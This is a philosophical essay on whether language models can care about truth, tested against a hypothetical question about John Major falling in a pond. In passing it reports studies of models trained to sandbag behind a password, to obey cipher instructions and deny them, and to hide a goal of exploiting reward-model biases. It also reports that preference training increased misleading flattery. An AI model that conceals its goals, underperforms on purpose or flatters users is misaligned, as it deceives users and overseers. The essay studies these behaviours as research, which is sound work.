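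Not all of the test settings reward confession. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Wang and colleagues selected questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally and incorrectly when the wording implied that the user meant harm, such as stealing a neighbour's wifi password. It is debatable whether a model should help such a user, and they take no position on that. The best combination of training and prompting brought honesty to around 80% or higher in this setting. That result is hard to explain as a change of style, because a single letter can't have a humble or candid tone and the model can improve only by choosing the right option more often.

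The password-locked model also got better at mathematics without the password, reaching 58% of its unlocked performance with the best combination. Training on confessions about car repairs doesn't teach algebra, so the model probably already had the ability and the training made it more likely to use it.

Wang and colleagues also tried to confine honesty to a special mode, switched on by a marker in the prompt. But the models sometimes lied in that mode, and training them in it made them more honest outside it. If the models had learned only a writing style tied to the marker, the training should have had less effect when the marker was absent.

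### Questions that nobody checks

A regard for truth and a rewarded style can produce the same answers to the questions used in training, so the evidence has to come from other questions. Counting how often a model says "I don't know" to those questions is not enough, because two models can decline equally often for different reasons. Suppose two models each face 100 questions on a subject that no checker covered, and each would get 40 right if it answered them all. Both decline 50. If the first learned modesty only as a style and declines at random, it would give about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the second decides whether to answer based on whether it has the facts, it might give 38 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

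Transfer to new subjects doesn't show that a model is responsive to truth either, because bad habits transfer too. In *Machine Bullshit*, preference training on the shopping scenarios made misleading but literally true statements 57.8% more frequent in those scenarios and 7.9% more frequent in a collection covering a hundred other assistant roles. The second figure is weak evidence, since people often disagreed about which answers were misleading in this way. But a model that flatters customers about televisions may well flatter them about investment funds too, and this general habit would not make it any more responsive to truth. Better evidence would be that the model's answers depend on what is true, whatever the user wants to hear, even on questions where nobody checks the answers.

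A reward-seeking network could give such answers if it could detect that somebody would check them. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" in their prompts, partly because these might make a scenario look like a test. In one of their settings, Wang and colleagues trained a model to obey instructions written in a cipher and to deny knowing of any such instructions. Someone who couldn't read the cipher couldn't tell whether the denial was true. The best combination of training and prompting brought honesty to around 80% or higher in this setting too. The model might still have detected signs that its questioners could read the cipher, but its honesty here is harder to explain as a response to being checked than honesty about the capital of France.

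The results were much worse when the researchers asked a model about its own hidden goal. Earlier training had taught it to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. Honesty training got it to reveal what it was doing in 36% of its answers, compared with 10% for prompting alone. An outsider can't easily check what a model reports about its own goals, so regard for truth would matter most on questions like this. But Wang and colleagues are unsure how much the model knows about its goal, and some of its failures may be due to ignorance.

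## Which motivational descriptions fit a trained network

Even if researchers knew exactly what a network represents and how that affects its output, they could still disagree about whether to call it indifferent to truth. Words such as "indifferent", "aims at" and "cares about" are used mainly to describe people and animals, and it isn't obvious what a network must be like for them to apply.

### Indifference as an attitude

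In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) agrees with Hicks and his colleagues that chatbots behave rather like bullshitters. But she has two objections to applying Frankfurt's account to them directly.

Her first objection is that indifference may be an attitude, not just the lack of one. A juror who has heard both sides and doesn't mind who wins is indifferent to the verdict. Her chair doesn't mind either, but only because it can't mind anything. Hicks and his colleagues need indifference to include cases like the chair's, since they hold that ChatGPT would be a soft bullshitter even if it had no intentions. Frankfurt gives them some support when he says that the bullshitter "pays no attention" to the truth. But we usually say this of someone who could have paid attention. A driver may pay no attention to a stop sign, but it would be odd to say the same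 of her car. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, argues more bluntly that calling a non-agent indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

Fisher grants the weaker sense of "indifferent" for the sake of argument, but in that sense even an accurate barometer is indifferent to the truth.

Fisher's second objection is that something without intentions may not say anything. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it doesn't care about truth, but it may not have made any statements either. We could still talk about the conventional meaning of its sentences, but Hicks and his colleagues accuse ChatGPT of bullshitting, and Fisher points out that this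 activity requires a speaker.

### Answering without assessing

Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes or speakers. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a claim it has not assessed for truth. The definition excludes the wind, which doesn't respond to questions, and a chatbot that writes a short story on request, because the user didn't ask for facts.

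On this definition, a language model can stop bullshitting if its developers add suitable safeguards. A program could compare a draft answer with published sources before the user sees it, and delete or flag any claim that doesn't match. It could also recognise a factual question and pass it to a search engine or a calculator. Fisher doesn't require the answers to be true, or even the sources to be good, because a person who sincerely repeats what she read in a bad newspaper isn't a bullshitter. A model that checked its claims and released only the false ones wouldn't be a bullshitter either, though that would be close to lying.

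She illustrates the change with a question about John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell in a pond, although she knew of no such incident. It replied that he had stepped too close to the edge at a garden party or similar event in the summer of 1992, had come out soaked but smiling, and had often joked about it. In November she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no widely known or documented incident of this kind.

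ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but she says in a footnote that this was probably wrong, since other users still got false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. If an unchanged model invented the story half the time, it would give a story in October and a denial in November one time in four. Suppose instead that she had asked a hundred times each month, and that denials had mostly replaced the stories.

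Even this wouldn't establish that anything had assessed the claim, because ChatGPT might have learned to deny any embarrassing story about a politician. We could test this by also asking about embarrassing things that did happen. For example, Neil Kinnock, who led the Labour Party, fell over at the edge of the sea in Brighton in 1983 in front of photographers. If ChatGPT denied this too, it would have become more cautious but no more sensitive to the truth.

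It is also unclear what counts as assessing a claim. A geographer asked for the capital of France will say "Paris" without checking. If assessment has to be a separate step, she has not assessed her answer, but nobody would compare her with a bullshitter. If it's enough that her memory of the fact made her say "Paris" and not "Lyon", then a network might assess claims too, without any added safeguard, whenever an internal state that tracks the truth affects its answer. Fisher says that language models do not assess the truth of their output "as far as we know", but the steering experiments of 2026 suggest that some of them do something like assessing it.

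The definition also does not cover an estate agent who inspects a flooded cellar and tells every buyer that it is dry, because he did assess the claim before ignoring the result. Fisher comes closer to what matters when she introduces the definition and asks whether information that would confirm or refute a claim constrains the system's output. This is nearly the test for truth-sensitive output, and we can apply it without deciding whether networks have attitudes.

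### Whether the story was about John Major

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more general version of Fisher's second objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, although her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

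They think something similar is true of every word, because the same sounds could belong to many languages with different conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada, and the speaker's attitudes determine which conventions she is following. These attitudes needn't be conscious or complicated. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and to have said "bat" because of it.

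Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these simple attitudes. A model receives numbers in place of words, and the number for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat is meant. They think a model has no way of telling that its numbers stand for language, because engineers can train the same type of network on protein sequences or brain scans. Its sentences seem meaningful because readers supply a meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn true things by relying on it.

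On this view, neither ChatGPT's October story nor its November denial was about John Major, so the story wasn't false and the denial wasn't true. The answers therefore can't show that ChatGPT was indifferent to truth in October or had become more concerned about it by November. But a user who reads both answers as English will still be misled only by the first. Even if the meaning comes entirely from readers, we can ask whether a model's sentences would be true as readers understand them, and whether the model would produce different sentences if the facts were different.

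Some philosophers reply that meaning doesn't depend so heavily on the intentions of whoever produces the words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine a student who has never heard of Peano and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. They argue that she can refer to Peano because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him, and that a language model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must also intend to use the name as her source did. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, and so isn't talking about the emperor when he calls his pet.

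Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and they argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from the human text it learned from. They also think that cases where a model seems to refer to something new are a problem for this view. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds instead that a model's output can be meaningful, and true or false, because of what its designers intended.

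Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to the photocopier comparison with a thought experiment. Suppose people spoke a language with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on their writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model responds only to the statistics, not to whether its text makes sense. But a thermometer would also give the same reading if the weather changed and the heat reaching its bulb did not. It still responds to the weather, because the weather normally affects that heat. The meanings of words likewise affect which words people put together, so a model could respond to meaning through the statistics.

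Their claim about "bat" also describes only the first step of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain that later layers add context from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bat" can be quite different in a sentence about vampires and a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit beliefs are internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. Researchers can investigate whether a network has such units.

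The pond question suggests one way to do this, because another John Major taught philosophy in Paris about five hundred years ago. Researchers could look for an internal state that occurs when the text is about the prime minister but not when it is about the philosopher, then alter that state to see whether the answer switches from one man to the other. If it did, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the state represents a pattern in the text rather than a man. But they would have to explain why a state that distinguishes the two men and determines which one the answer describes isn't about either of them.

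At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever infer that language models have beliefs and desires directly from their ability to answer questions and make suggestions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye wouldn't accept that ChatGPT answers questions in any sense that requires beliefs. The argument also wouldn't settle whether ChatGPT cares about truth, since a complete agent may be a conscientious historian or a bullshitter. To decide which one wrote the pond story, Cappelen and Dever would need to know more about ChatGPT's particular beliefs and desires.

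### The interpretation that predicts best

Dennett's intentional stance lets us attribute particular beliefs and desires to a system without first settling what they are made of. We assume the system is rational, suppose it has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Most people predict a chess program this way, by assuming it wants to save its queen rather than by trying to follow its code. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, calls the stance practically indispensable for evaluating language models by their behaviour. Philosophers known as interpretationists go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in complex ways that those beliefs and desires best explain.

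Hicks and his colleagues use the stance to support their claim that ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter. They say we will make bad predictions if we assume it wants to convey the truth. If we assume it is hallucinating, we will try to correct its inputs, an approach they say has had limited success at best. But if we assume it wants to pass for a normal person in conversation, they think we will better predict where it goes wrong.

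This argument relies on ChatGPT's behaviour as well as its design, so it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, but its conclusion must change if the behaviour does. The proposed desire to seem normal is also too vague to predict what ChatGPT would say about the pond. A normal person might play along with a funny story about a politician, or might say that she had never heard of it. The desire fits the October and November answers about equally well, so neither is much evidence for it.

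We can compare more definite interpretations by counting their correct predictions. Suppose we ask about 50 odd incidents that happened and 50 that somebody invented, all of which sound equally likely. In October, the model confirms 48 of the real incidents and 40 of the invented ones. In November, it confirms 45 of the real ones and 10 of the invented ones. With these imaginary figures, three interpretations would predict the following numbers of answers correctly:

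| Interpretation | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to tell the truth and knows what happened | 58 | 85 |
| It wants to go along with the user | 88 | 55 |
| It wants to avoid embarrassing anyone | 12 | 45 |

An interpretationist could reasonably take these results as evidence that the model had come to care more about truth. But she interprets beliefs and desires together, so she could also explain the October answers by supposing that the model wanted to tell the truth but believed whatever the question implied. To test this, we could give the October model a reliable record of everything Major did in the summer of 1992, with no mention of a pond, and then have a user who clearly hopes for a funny story ask the question again. If the model still said that Major fell into a pond despite the record, belief in what the question implied would be a poor explanation.

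Critics of the stance can object that it makes desires too easy to have. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but few people think it really wants anything. Interpretationists answer that the behaviour must be complex enough to need such an explanation, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models meet this condition. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, an older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the other role. More recent systems that write software can break a large task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that they want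 the program to work.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to explaining a model's behaviour by its desires, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change that behaviour. Suppose "Describe the time when John Major fell in a pond" produced a story, while "Did John Major ever fall in a pond?" produced a denial. Neither a desire for truth nor a desire to please would explain both answers very well on its own. We could add that the model wants to please only when a request takes the incident for granted. But if every new wording requires another exception like this, attributing desires to the model no longer helps us predict its answers.

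Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the different answers might still serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The model would then have told different people different things without changing its beliefs, as liars do. But unless we can use the supposed goal to predict which wording will elicit the story, this suggestion is only a way of saving the theory.

### Goals as states that steer behaviour

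Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think that a system has a belief or desire only if it has an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing its behaviour. On this view, successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it is not enough to show that it has them. Two systems could give the same answers even though only one of them wanted anything.

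Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have internal representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without being told the rules or shown a board. Using probes, researchers could still tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers change such representations in a network, its output often changes too.

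A representation of the board resembles a belief more than a desire. It helps determine which moves are legal, but it doesn't by itself favour winning over losing. A signal that distinguished true claims from false ones would have the same limitation. To care about truth in the representationalist's sense, a network would also need a state that used this signal to steer it towards true answers by whatever means suited the situation. The same state might lead it to look something up, contradict a user, or admit that it didn't know. If each of these behaviours came from a separate habit that training had happened to reward, the network might be just as reliable on familiar questions, but it would be harder to say that it had truth as a goal.

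Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They note that users set most of the goals that today's software-writing systems pursue, and that each session typically begins with no memory of the last one. A human assistant who works for whoever hires her and forgets each job afterwards might still have real desires while she is working. A new form of the worry about instability is harder to answer. An internal state that guides behaviour after one wording of a question but not after another may not play a regular enough role to count as a belief or a desire.

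A representationalist could explain the change in the pond answers in several ways, only some of which involve a change in concern. Perhaps nothing in the October network distinguished real incidents from invented ones, and later training taught the November network to tell them apart. In that case, the network became better informed, and its earlier story was more like an ignorant guess. Perhaps both networks contained a signal that the incident was invented, but it affected the answer only in November. That would be the best evidence of a change in something like concern, because the same information would have begun to govern what the system asserted. Or perhaps the signal had no effect in either month, and the denial came from a new habit of rejecting strange stories.

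Researchers with access to both networks could distinguish these explanations by probing for the signal and then steering along it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect such questions to become easier for representationalists to settle, since researchers can inspect every activation in a network but have nothing like this access to a human brain. But as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues, interpretability research also has to study how a model behaves across different contexts. For example, a state that made the network accurate about politicians but not about its own mistakes would be a much narrower goal than truth.

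As with the frog's visual state, it could also be unclear whether the network's state was directed at truth or at whatever a well-informed reader would accept. To tell which, researchers would need cases where the network had good evidence that well-informed readers were wrong, and would have to check which answer the state made more likely.

### The character who answers

Another view is that the character whose words the network produces may care about things, even though the network itself doesn't. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then use ordinary words such as "wants" and "believes" for the character without assuming that the underlying model wants or believes anything.

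They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The model had not settled on an object, even though the character it was playing said it had one in mind from the start.

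The pond story may have arisen the same way. If the October model had generated its answer again, Major might have fallen in during a charity walk in 1994. The character would have remembered a definite incident each time, even though the model's answer was not based on any particular incident.

This view handles instability better than the others. Shakespeare wrote both Iago and Cordelia, and we don't expect them to agree about honesty. Likewise, we needn't expect one set of concerns from a network that can write as a flat-earther or an astronomer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related idea, in which each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday. On that account, the ChatGPT that told the pond story never changed its mind, because the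 October and November answers came from two different agents.

The main difficulty is that a character's concern for truth may have no effect on whether what he says is true. Sherlock Holmes cares a great deal about accuracy. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", he identifies the murder weapon as a swamp adder, which he calls the deadliest snake in India. Within the story, Holmes is a careful expert who got it right, but no such species exists. The accuracy of what Holmes says about real snakes depended on what Arthur Conan Doyle knew and whether he used it.

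A chatbot's character is in the same position, since whether it gets the facts right depends on what the network represents and whether that information reaches its answers. But the comparison with a novelist is imperfect. Conan Doyle had aims of his own, such as selling stories, and chose Holmes's words to serve them. If the network has no aims, its mechanisms produce the character's words without serving any such further purpose. When those mechanisms reliably use information about the world to keep the character accurate, it is less clear that the character's concern for truth is merely fictional.

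The character's concern for truth may also be shallow. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2025 argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that current methods of training models to behave well create tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than a real capacity to weigh one norm against another. Pretraining, later training, the system prompt and the user's instructions all influence a model's behaviour, with no clear order of priority. A character formed in this way might insist on accuracy only until a user asked it to relax. People also speak more loosely at parties than in court, but someone who cares about truth can usually tell the two settings apart.

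On this view, the November denial could show a real change in concern, but the change would be in the character that ChatGPT played by default. We could test this by asking the October version to answer as a careful historian who never reports an incident without a source. If the historian denied the pond incident but still confirmed Kinnock's fall in Brighton, then the network could already tell the two apart, and the default character was less careful than it could have been. If the historian described the pond incident too, and supplied a footnote, the fault would lie in the network, and a more scrupulous character would not have corrected it.
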